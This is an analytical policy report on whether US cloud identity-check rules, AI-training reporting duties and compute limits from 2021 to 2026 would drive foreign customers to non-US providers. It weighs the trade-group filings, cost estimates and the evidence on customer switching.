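# The argument that US cloud identity checks and compute limits drive foreign customers to other providers

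## What would the rules ask of cloud providers and their foreign customers?

US cloud companies rent computing power to businesses, universities and governments worldwide. Since 2021 the US government has drafted rules on who those foreign customers may be and how much AI computing power they may buy or rent, out of concern about hackers and, later, Chinese AI developers. Companies and trade groups often reply that customers will move to Chinese, European or home-grown clouds, and that US security will suffer. In this report, "customer diversion" means customers, lawful or restricted, leaving US providers for others because of US rules. Official texts often use "diversion" instead to mean smuggling controlled chips to a forbidden buyer or country.

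How plausible the prediction is depends a lot on the rule. A customer who has to fill in a form has less reason to leave than one whose provider is no longer allowed to sell to it.

### Renting one computer, and renting thousands

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the basic cloud product. The customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them, while the provider owns and maintains the machines. The term covers free trials, virtual slices of shared servers, and whole machines reserved for one client. Most of this business is hosting web shops, payroll systems, backups and company databases, which have little to do with frontier AI.

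Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most cloud customers buy. In 2023 US officials set a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations for training runs they wanted to know about. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years to complete such a run, while 30,000 chips could complete it in about three months. Each chip works on only part of the model or the data, so the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results and have to be in a cluster with very fast links. Few organizations own a cluster that large, and the obvious alternative is to rent one.

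### Why the chip rules did not reach the cloud

US export controls developed to cover things that cross borders. A company needs a license to ship a controlled chip to China, but it ships nothing to China when a Chinese customer logs in to use the same chip in a data center in Virginia or Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009), the Commerce Department office that writes the export controls, concluded in reply to a letter that selling computing capacity over "grid" and cloud networks was not subject to the export regulations. BIS (2014) revisited that opinion when a company asked about online stores whose customers use a program without downloading it. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014, and data centers could still give remote access to customers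 in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

The gap mattered little until October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The following May, CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) warned that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips through a cloud provider. Some lawyers have since stated this more firmly than others, but according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), BIS still did not treat cloud services as exports in January 2026.

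### Forms, reports and limits

Three sorts of rule come up in the debate, and they fall on very different groups of customers.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a cloud provider to establish and verify each customer's identity. As the Commerce Department proposed it in 2024, the rule would apply to every foreign customer of a US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, including a student renting a small server. It does not limit what a verified customer may rent.

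A reporting rule requires the provider to tell the government when a foreign customer trains a very large AI model. It would cover only the few foreign companies and laboratories that work at that scale, and it would not stop them from training.

A compute limit is a cap or license requirement on the AI computing power that a customer or country may buy or rent. Cooperating may not help the customer, because the decision depends on its location or ownership. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, and the remote access rule of November 2026 applies based on where the customer or its parent is headquartered. A hotel chain in Lyon would have to identify itself under a KYC rule but would probably not notice either of these compute limits.

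Compute limits need a unit, and the export regulations use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. The bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and if a chip works at several sizes the highest result counts. Manufacturers' published speeds usually count the multiplication and the addition separately already, so one can multiply the published figure by the bit length directly. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, and the score comes out the same. (Marketing figures for the H100 are often double these, because they assume a shortcut called sparsity that the formula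 leaves out.)

TPP adds up across chips, so 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the November 2026 rule's threshold at 12 million, or about 760 H100s. TPP measures the speed of a fleet of chips, not the total work they do, so a company that stays under a TPP limit can still carry out a large training run, only more slowly.

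### Where the 2024 proposal came from

The identity checks began as a measure against hacking. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump issued Executive Order 13984, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which directed the Commerce Department to propose them. According to the order, foreign hackers rent US servers, carry out an attack, then move to new servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can get through the legal process. Foreign resellers, who buy US cloud capacity and sell it on, make the hackers even harder to trace. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

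The Commerce Department based the rules on the president's emergency economic powers, chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, rather than on export control law. It could therefore regulate cloud accounts whether or not renting a chip counted as an export.

Trump gave the department 180 days. It issued a preliminary notice in September 2021, received 21 comments, and had still not produced a proposal when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Biden added two demands: reports on foreign customers who train large AI models, and identity checks by foreign resellers. (Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025. The identity checks rested on his own.)

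The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the resulting proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (89 Fed. Reg. 5698), on 29 January 2024 and accepted comments until 29 April. BIS expected to give providers up to a year to comply after any final version.

### A foreign company opens an account

Under the proposal, each US provider would need a written customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. A customer might be a Portuguese company that makes appointment software for dental clinics and wants a few servers. Its founder owns 55 percent, an investor in Madrid owns 30 percent, and employees own the remaining 15 percent in small holdings. The company is run by a hired chief executive who owns no shares.

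The provider first has to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons", which includes citizens, permanent residents, US-registered entities and anyone located in the United States. If they all are, the rule no longer applies. A beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The founder and the investor meet the ownership test, and the employees do not. The chief executive probably counts through control, though BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. The rule can also affect American firms. For example, a Delaware start-up with a 30 percent shareholder living in Bangalore would have a foreign beneficial owner to verify.

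The Portuguese company then hands over, at a minimum:

- its business name and every other name it trades under
- its principal place of business, the country whose law it is organized under, and the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- how it will pay, with card, account or wallet numbers
- an email address and a telephone number

The provider would also log the internet addresses from which the company accesses or administers the account, with dates and times. It would also need the same kind of identifying information for the founder and the other foreign beneficial owners. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security left them out because it considered them unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

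The provider must then verify the customer's identity. It may use documents, other methods, or both, as long as it reaches a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The draft is not quite consistent about timing. It calls for verification before the account is opened, but it also has providers set terms for customers who use an account while checks continue, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. If the checks fail, the provider follows its own written program, which sets out when to refuse, monitor or close the account and what redress an honest customer has.

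Once the dental-software company passes the identity check, it must tell the provider about any new beneficial owner and expect periodic rechecks. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account is closed or last used. It also certifies its program to the Commerce Department every year. That filing covers methods, totals and details of accounts whose holders remain unverified, so the company's own file would normally stay with the provider unless investigators asked for it. The company never needs permission from the US government.

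### Resellers, subsidiaries and exemptions

If the company bought US capacity from a reseller in Lisbon instead, it would still face the checks, because foreign resellers would have to run an equivalent program. The US provider would be responsible for that program. It would have to collect the reseller's information each year, produce the reseller's written program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a failure.

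The rules would not cover all of a US provider's foreign operations, because BIS proposed that a US provider's foreign subsidiary should not count as a US provider. This could matter a great deal, since large US clouds commonly sell in Europe through local subsidiaries. A subsidiary that resells its parent's capacity might still qualify as a foreign reseller, but the draft is unclear on this.

A provider could also ask to be exempt from the identity checks. It would have to show that it runs a program to detect and stop abuse by watching for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or odd account activity. Cooperating with law enforcement and belonging to an industry group that shares threat data would count in its favor. An exempt provider would still have to file the reports on AI training.

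### Reports on large AI models

A provider would have to report, within 15 days, any transaction that results or could result in a foreign person training a large AI model that might help to carry out or automate cyberattacks. The duty would apply if the provider knew of such a transaction or was aware that one was highly probable, and deliberately ignoring the signs would not exempt it. In one of the draft's examples, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the credits will be used to train such a model.

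In the report, the provider would name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations in the run, and give its start and end dates and the main type of AI chip used. The provider would also describe the security around the finished model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), including any breach in the last four years, and the tools it uses to detect such runs. Detecting them implies that providers observe some of what customers do with the machines, which a foreign AI developer might mind more than the identity form.

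The draft contains no compute threshold. BIS would set the technical conditions later, in separate interpretive rules. Biden's order set an interim threshold of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. The dental company would be far below that threshold even if it trained a model to read X-rays.

### Special measures and penalties

The proposal's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce forbid US cloud providers to serve a foreign person, or set conditions on that service. The Secretary would first have to find that the person had a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to people who did. The Secretary could do the same to a whole country with a significant number of such users or sellers, so a company there could lose its account even if it had done nothing wrong.

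Some of the 21 commenters in 2021 already warned that the mere threat of special measures would lose US companies business, as foreign customers moved to providers headquartered abroad. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary must consider whether it would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage and whether it would harm legitimate business.

A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal is unclear about how much warning customers would get, which matters considerably to a company that has to move its systems to another cloud. Under BIS's explanatory text, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the draft regulation, providers would have at least 180 days before they must act.

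The maximum civil penalty per violation would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Most of the duties fall on providers, so they would also bear most of the risk of penalties. A cautious provider might turn away a small customer it has doubts about rather than argue over the customer's documents.

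### The later rules

- 2 October 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets vetted foreign data centers receive chips without individual licenses.
- 15 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, sets worldwide licensing and country tiers for advanced AI chips.
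- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster recount.
- January 2026: the House passes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, as Crowell & Moring report.
- 15 January 2026: a chip-licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires recipients to run KYC checks against unauthorized remote access.
- 31 May 2026: guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still need a license.
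- 19 November 2026: the remote access rule takes effect, with a license requirement for chips bound for data centers that serve such companies on a large scale.

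## What exactly does the argument claim?

Opponents have made roughly the same prediction about each of these rules, usually in a sentence or two. In ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, warned that honest customers abroad "might simply opt to go with an alternative non-U.S. cloud provider". That is a claim about business. A conclusion about national security needs four premises:

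1. Burden: the rule adds cost, delay, exposure or uncertainty for customers of US clouds.
2. Switching: enough customers care about this to go elsewhere.
3. Supply: a non-US provider can serve them adequately.
4. Security: their departure harms US security more than the rule helps it.

If any of these four premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. If customers already hand over everything the rule requires, they have no new reason to leave. If they dislike the rule but stay, it is only a nuisance. If no foreign cloud has the machines they need, they stay or do without. And if they leave for a provider that poses no threat, US companies lose money but the country is about as safe as before. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion only about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴).

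A rule can be bad even if this argument against it fails. ITIF also expects hackers to get around identity checks with stolen payment details and shell companies. So does the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of hosting, cloud and domain-name companies that would have to pay for the checks. That objection could be reason enough to reject the rule even if no customers left. It also bears on the security premise, because the less a rule achieves, the fewer customers need to leave for it to do more harm than good.

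The burden premise is a comparison between a US provider and the customer's next best option. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that cloud companies already collect a wide range of customer information, much of it for billing, so requiring a name and a card number adds little. Ownership checks would add more, since the Internet Infrastructure Coalition reports that providers rarely ask who owns a customer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) expected companies to already have ownership details on hand for their banks, so the provider would do most of the verification work. They also wanted allied governments to adopt the same checks, in which case a customer would gain little by moving to an allied country's cloud.

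A rule can burden foreign clouds more than American ones, which could push some customers toward US companies. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argues that the design of the January 2025 rule gives Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign providers.

### Who might leave

Ordinary businesses, like the Portuguese dental-software company, mostly mind delay, paperwork and price. ITIF expects sign-ups to be slow because providers would have to remotely check identity documents and business registrations from all over the world, in many languages. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thinks corporate customers would have an especially strong incentive to leave because their ownership details are commercially sensitive.

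Privacy-seeking users object to being identified at all, so a quicker form does not help. Some want to avoid junk mail or identity theft, and others are hiding from their own governments. The coalition is particularly worried about people in repressive countries who rely on virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic and hide where it comes from. Egan and Heim, who support identity checks, concede that if the United States acted alone, it could push customers who highly value privacy toward places with lighter regulation. But their scheme would apply only to the very largest AI customers, so it would exempt nearly all private individuals.

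Governments wary of Washington care more about US power over the provider than about the identity check itself. A ministry can rule out American clouds for a whole public sector, so one decision may move thousands of accounts. ITIF points to France, which has used the CLOUD Act to justify a certification scheme that largely excludes US clouds. That 2018 law lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. ITIF expects France to use identity checks in the same way. But if a ministry had already decided to leave because of the CLOUD Act, critics should not blame identity checks for its departure.

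Finally, a rule may succeed by driving away the customers it aims to stop. These are hackers for the identity checks, and mainly Chinese AI developers for the November 2026 remote access rule. BIS (2026) says the remote access rule is meant to keep anyone from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. David Feith, a former US official, told the Senate in June 2026 that China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, and that what it has is of lower quality. If he is right, a Chinese developer who has to use domestic machines will probably train smaller models, or train them more slowly, as the rule's supporters intend.

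Losing these customers may also be a failure. A developer who finds equally good machines elsewhere loses very little, while the United States may lose something. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that US intelligence agencies might be able to learn about Chinese AI through the American clouds that Chinese developers use, and that new restrictions could spur Beijing to make its own chips faster. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warns that hackers could move to foreign hosts that do not cooperate with investigators. For these customers, the useful question is how much they can still do after they leave.

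The argument's four premises have to hold for the same customers. It looks stronger than it is if one combines privacy-minded individuals' dislike of identity checks, small web hosts' ready alternatives, and the harm to security from a foreign laboratory training AI on Chinese chips. An individual with one small server can move it in an afternoon, usually without harming US security. The laboratory's move might matter a great deal, but the laboratory needs thousands of linked chips, and few providers have them to rent.

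### Where they would go

If a company moves from Amazon to a French cloud such as OVHcloud, Amazon loses revenue, but the harm to US security is probably small. France is a treaty ally, and a French cloud that offers advanced AI computing is likely to run on Nvidia chips, so US export rules still apply. As Morrison Foerster describe it, the November 2026 license requirement is tied to the chips, so it also covers foreign-owned data centers. Egan and Heim would use US control over chip exports to enforce identity checks abroad, since countries that refused could ultimately lose access to US chips.

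A move to Huawei is more serious because Huawei is subject to Chinese law and designs its own AI chips. The Chinese government may be able to obtain the customer's data, the US government cannot switch the service off, and the customer's fees help fund chips that compete with Nvidia's. Tan thinks Southeast Asian countries that turned away from US chips might also turn away from US technical standards and data rules.

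US export law has long made a similar distinction. An exporter may argue that a control is pointless because foreigners sell the same thing, and BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out how the government judges such claims. For buyers outside a list of controlled countries, a foreign product ordinarily does not count as available if they can get it only under a license from a government that cooperates with US controls. A French supplier subject to French controls coordinated with the US would therefore not normally undermine a US rule, but a Chinese supplier might.

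A cloud provider in the customer's own country may or may not depend on the US. An Indonesian operator, for example, depends on US licenses if it runs Nvidia chips but not if it runs Huawei chips. Tan reports a worry that the cost of vetting customers will push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. That could weaken the US position even if every customer stayed with the same provider, so customer counts would not show it.

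### Leaving, and never signing up

Moving a running system between clouds is slow and expensive. Less than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year, according to the *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Providers charge fees to move data out, and their services differ enough that a customer may have to rebuild software and retrain staff. Most existing customers would probably accept a lot of paperwork to avoid switching.

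New customers have nothing to move, so the barriers to switching don't keep them with US providers. A start-up that picks a non-US cloud because it dislikes the identity form may stay for years because of the same barriers, and no US provider will record it as a lost customer. A rule could therefore leave the existing customer base almost intact for some time while much of the growth goes to non-US providers. The barriers may be coming down, at least in Britain, where Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* describes promises by Amazon and Microsoft to act on transfer fees and on how well their services work with other clouds.

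Losing a customer also does not always mean losing a sale. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had sold out its capacity for 2026 and most of it for 2027. If a foreign AI laboratory cancelled a large order, another buyer would probably take the chips. Jassy has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but his claim fits the 37 percent growth in AWS sales reported in *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). AWS holds back some capacity for customers who rent on demand, so the shortage is better evidence about AI laboratories than about the dental-software company.

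US providers can lose market share while their sales rise. If the market grows by 30 percent and their share drops from 80 to 75 percent, their sales still rise by about 22 percent. The distinction matters because sales fund research and new data centers, while market share roughly indicates how much of the world's computing depends on companies that Washington can regulate. The relevant share is that of all US providers combined, because one can gain share as another loses it. The CMA found that AWS had lost share of the infrastructure market in Britain and the European Economic Area since 2020, but Microsoft had gained.

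### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Sign-up takes much longer at US clouds than at foreign ones, or reveals more about the customer | Foreign clouds ask for the same information, or customers already supply it |
| Switching | Sign-ups fall among customers under the rule and hold steady among exempt ones | Customers complain, then sign up or renew anyway |
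| Supply | Foreign clouds deliver comparable computing power, on time and in the amounts needed | Customers who try to leave meet waiting lists or slower chips |
| Security | Investigators lose trails they could once follow, or targeted developers train equally good models elsewhere | Lawful customers go mainly to allied clouds, and targeted ones end up with less computing power |

Warnings from providers are weak evidence of switching, because a company that opposes a rule has a strong incentive to repeat its customers' threats to leave. Total sales are not much better as evidence, because rapid growth can hide lost business. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Google Cloud's sales grew by 103 percent (Haranas 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). If customers moved 1 percent of that spending to other providers,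 the shift would be about $1.7 billion a quarter and very hard to see amid such growth.

A comparison between similar customers would be more convincing. The 2024 proposal did not treat a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider. If such checks took effect, researchers could compare sign-ups for the same service through the American parent and through subsidiaries the rule did not cover. A gap that opened when the checks began would be good evidence that customers cared about them. Researchers would also have to find out where the missing customers went, because some might have signed up with a subsidiary, in which case the American group would not have lost their business.

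The government's foreign-availability criteria are a good starting point for assessing supply. The product must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective, and be of comparable quality, including performance and service life. Exporters can support a claim with catalogs, trade articles, photographs or eyewitness statements. The procedure covers goods, software and technology controlled for national security, so a cloud company could not use it to challenge an identity check, but the same standards would suit a claim about Chinese clouds. A brochure for a Huawei AI service shows that the product exists, but not that Huawei can supply thousands of chips to foreign customers, and Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. Even when the government finds that a foreign product meets all four criteria, the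 president may keep the control, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries to end the supply.

Evidence on security is the hardest to get. Attacks prevented by identity checks would leave little trace, and so would a foreign government's secret copying of data from its own country's cloud. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications reported on foreign abuse of US infrastructure in 2023. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition notes that the committee had not been briefed on any rigorous study of the trade-offs between ways of telling foreign abusers from domestic ones. The coalition uses this to criticize the Commerce Department for proposing a costly rule without showing that it would work. But no such study supports the coalition's own prediction that customers would move to providers more exposed to hackers or foreign governments.

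## Would identity checks have driven ordinary customers away in 2024?

The Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments on the identity-check proposal (Friedman, 2024, *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). In long filings sent before the 29 April 2024 deadline, several trade groups for cloud and software companies predicted that the checks would send customers to foreign clouds. None estimated how many customers would leave.

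In 2021, the industry made a narrower version of this prediction. Commenters who warned of lost business were referring to the special measures, under which the Secretary of Commerce could cut off a person or a whole country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though most expected it to be costly and some thought that hackers would get around it. But *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), from the think tank ITIF, singled out the identity checks as particularly problematic. By 2024, trade groups were predicting that the checks alone would drive customers away.

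### Why customers might go

A new cloud customer can often start a server within minutes of entering a card number. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, worried that US clouds would have to make people wait while staff checked documents in many languages. Foreign clouds would not have to do this, so BSA warned that customers "may shift to foreign providers". This is the most specific of the predictions, and the department could have dealt with it easily. BSA asked it to let customers use their accounts during the checks, and the draft already required providers to set terms for customers who were still being checked.

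The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put more weight on disclosure and price. It expected some people to give up on the services, some to lie on the form, and others to choose a non-US provider. Only the last group would count as diverted customers as the term is used here. The coalition also said that foreign competitors would not have to rebuild their sign-up systems, so they could charge less.

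The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has nearly 400 members, including cloud providers. It tied its prediction largely to the reports on AI training. A provider can normally see how much computing power a customer uses and on what kind of machine, but it cannot see what the customer is training, so to fill in the report it would have to ask for details that customers regard as secret. SIIA thought foreign customers might respond by moving their work to foreign clouds or to "less secure on-premises infrastructure", meaning their own machines.

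Very few customers train models large enough to interest the government, but the draft did not set a size threshold. SIIA warned that the draft defined training so broadly that providers would have to demand information from nearly all their foreign customers. It also found the draft unclear on whether small adjustments to an existing model would count. BSA asked the department to write the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's AI order into the rule. With that change, the Portuguese dental-software company and nearly all other ordinary customers would no longer have had a reason to leave because of the AI reports.

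Eleven associations wrote in a joint letter, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), that foreign customers might suspect US providers of collecting personal data to pass to the police, and that this could put them off US services. ITIF similarly argued in its 2024 filing that providers could lose their customers' trust over even the appearance of US government interference. On this argument, a shorter form would not help much, because the form itself matters less than what customers think the US government will do with the information.

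A provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so it would have to question US customers too. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) makes the boldest forecast, that this would push "most Americans" to stop using domestic services entirely. The group gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to believe because most Americans who rent a server have already given the provider a name, an email address and a card number.

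Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, warned in its own comment that the rule would weaken national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to their own less secure machines (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft also objected and asked the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". But it argued for targeted know-your-customer rules rather than none (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

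### Many predictions, little evidence

The trade groups' filings contain no customer survey, sign-up data or example of a customer who had threatened to leave. ITIF argued by analogy with the CLOUD Act, which France had already used against US clouds. The analogy is a reasonable guide to what a French ministry might do, but it offers little evidence of what an ordinary foreign business would do. SIIA asserted that legitimate businesses "easily can move their workloads" to non-US providers, but the British competition authority found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch cloud provider in a year.

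Better evidence probably existed, because a company with millions of accounts can measure how many people give up when it adds a question to its sign-up form, or when it asks for a telephone number in one country but not another. Such a figure would put a rough upper limit on the losses at sign-up, though it would not show where people went. None of the trade groups provided one from its members.

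The forecasts in these filings are also not independent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and SIIA each filed alone and also signed the joint letter, and SIIA and Amazon described the danger in nearly the same words. Most of the signatories represent companies that would have had to pay for the checks. But two foreign signatories, a Japanese electronics and IT association and the Washington office of German industry, presumably have members that are customers of US clouds. Their signatures suggest that some foreign businesses disliked the proposal, but not that those businesses would have left.

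The department had no better numbers. It published a regulatory impact analysis with the proposal, as US agencies must for significant rules, and counted seven kinds of compliance cost, from reading the rule to filing the annual certification, but it did not count lost customers. It came closest when it said that it expected foreign resellers to comply and so did not anticipate any effect on US providers beyond the cost of compliance. In effect, it assumed that no reseller would switch to a foreign supplier.

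That omission could matter more than anything the department counted. SIIA put the revenue of the US infrastructure-as-a-service industry at $48.6 billion. A loss of about 0.35 percent of that would equal the department's highest estimate of the rule's total annual cost. Lost revenue overstates the harm to a company, though, because the company no longer pays to serve the customer. The department did not put a value on the rule's benefits either, because it lacked the data.

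### Twenty minutes or several months?

The two sides exchanged figures on the cost of the checks, which affects customers indirectly. A provider would probably absorb a cost of $39 per check for all but the smallest accounts, but at $500 it would have to charge for the check or turn small customers away.

| | Commerce Department | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 20 minutes of staff time | 31 to 210 days to complete a bank review |
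| Cost per check | $39 | $500 to $4,500 per bank review |
| Designing or building the program | About $9,400 of a manager's time | Upwards of $1 million for a smaller company |
| New accounts to check, per provider per year | 100 to 1,000 | Many times more |
| Companies affected | 25 to 1,837 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| Total cost per year | $270,672 to $171.7 million | $2.5 billion |

The $2.5 billion figure comes from SIIA, and the other critics' figures come from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. The department's $39 is the cost of 20 minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, a rate from the cost tables in the Federal Register (2024). That may be about right for an individual with a passport, but it looks low for the dental-software company, where someone would have to verify the company, its founder, the investor in Madrid and probably the chief executive.

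The estimated number of checks is a bigger problem. The low estimate is 2,000 checks a year for the whole US cloud industry, based on 20 providers with 100 new accounts each. But the department noted that four large providers dominate the market, and any one of them surely opens more than 2,000 foreign accounts a year. The high estimate is about 1.8 million checks, but it includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which the department did not expect the rule to affect. The range is too wide, and the counts behind it too doubtful, to be of much use in judging what the rule would have cost.

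The coalition took its bank figures from a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in high numbers. Nearly all the banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff on customer checks, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 checks a month. At 150 working hours a month, that is between 19 and 225 staff hours per check. No bank spends that long on an ordinary current account, and a large bank opens far more than 4,000 of those a month. The survey must mostly describe reviews of large corporate clients with complicated ownership.

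Such a review is a fair comparison for a multinational signing a large cloud contract, but not for someone renting a small server. The times in the table are also not directly comparable, because the department counted minutes of work, while the banks reported the total time a review took, much of it presumably spent waiting for documents.

SIIA's total has a similar weakness. SIIA noted that US banks had spent $25 billion on customer checks in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue, and applied the same share to cloud companies. But the same filing warned against easy comparisons between the two, because opening a cloud account works very differently and because banks have international agreements on identity checks that cloud companies lack. The lack of agreements could make checks harder for cloud companies than for banks, but SIIA's calculation doesn't show that they would need to spend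 the same share of their revenue.

The coalition's $1 million estimate is more useful, although it comes from one unnamed member. It covers at least a year of engineering work on systems that providers had built to take payments and send invoices. Those systems would also have to collect identity documents and compare them with live photographs, probably through an outside vendor. The department had budgeted two weeks of a manager's time to design the program and nothing for software.

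Set-up costs fall much harder on small companies. If a host spent $1 million on set-up and checked 1,000 new accounts a year for ten years, the set-up cost would be $100 per account, on top of the cost of each check. For a customer renting a $5-a-month server, that equals 20 months of payments. Amazon could spend far more on its system, but the cost would be negligible when spread over millions of accounts. The claim that checks would make US providers more expensive is therefore plausible for small hosts and weak for the large clouds that earn most of the industry's revenue.

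### Would the checks have caught hackers?

Customer losses would be easier to accept if the checks had stopped many attacks. The president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives, studied this at the White House's request and approved its recommendations on 26 September 2023 (Blumenfeld, 2023, *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*). NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concludes that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse and could cause friction with allies whose help the United States needs against hackers.

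The committee's main reason was that providers cannot quickly and reliably tell foreign customers from domestic ones. Attackers already disguise their traffic as American, and they would have more reason to if a rule applied only to foreigners. The committee also warned against copying the banks' system of suspicious-activity reports without further study. It did not know which cloud activity would be suspicious enough to report, or how the reports would help.

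Nearly every industry filing in 2024 relied on this conclusion, and it deserves some weight, but it is less independent than it looks. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom co-chaired the subcommittee that ran the study, according to a meeting summary from NSTAC (2023). The White House had also asked for recommendations that kept a "voluntary, private sector-driven" approach, so the committee's opposition to a mandatory rule was not very surprising. The committee was judging the checks in President Trump's 2021 order, which included national identification numbers that the department later left out. It had seen no rigorous studies of the alternatives, so its conclusion is expert opinion.

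Supporters of the checks argued that a verified name would give investigators somewhere to start with attackers who are hard to trace because they keep changing servers or rent through foreign resellers. Even using false names would take effort, since an attacker who uses 200 accounts would need 200 convincing identities.

Identity checks at sign-up would probably stop careless attackers more often than professional ones, because professionals can buy accounts that someone else has already opened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen cloud logins, many of them for accounts that their owners no longer use. A sign-up check doesn't cover those accounts. The advisory committee also expected the trade in false identities to grow to meet demand.

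Some supporters wanted the checks for other reasons. The Motion Picture Association represents the major Hollywood studios, which would like to know who runs pirate websites. In a February 2022 filing, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites and opposes, the association argued that infrastructure as a service included web hosting, domain registration, online advertising services and payment processors. The department partly agreed, including services that speed up or relay web traffic but leaving out domain registration.

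A broad definition might help the studios, but it would also extend identity checks to many more ordinary customers. The coalition feared that anyone starting a blog would have to prove who they were. Such customers have little at stake, so they are among the most likely to abandon a form.

The coalition's fallback proposals show how hard it is to make checks both easy for customers and useful. It wanted to exempt all products sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. For other products, it wanted providers to be able to treat customers as American if they said they were, had a US billing address or signed up from a US internet address. Few honest customers would leave over a check like that, but a hacker in another country could pass it by claiming to be American. For this reason, ITIF thought a rule limited to foreigners could work only if Americans had to prove their identity too.

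### The exemption

Providers might have been able to get an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program for deterring abuse. The eleven associations asked the department to emphasize these programs over identity checks, and SIIA wanted the programs to replace the checks. The associations said many of their members already did much of what such a program would involve, including analyzing account behavior and shutting down suspicious activity.

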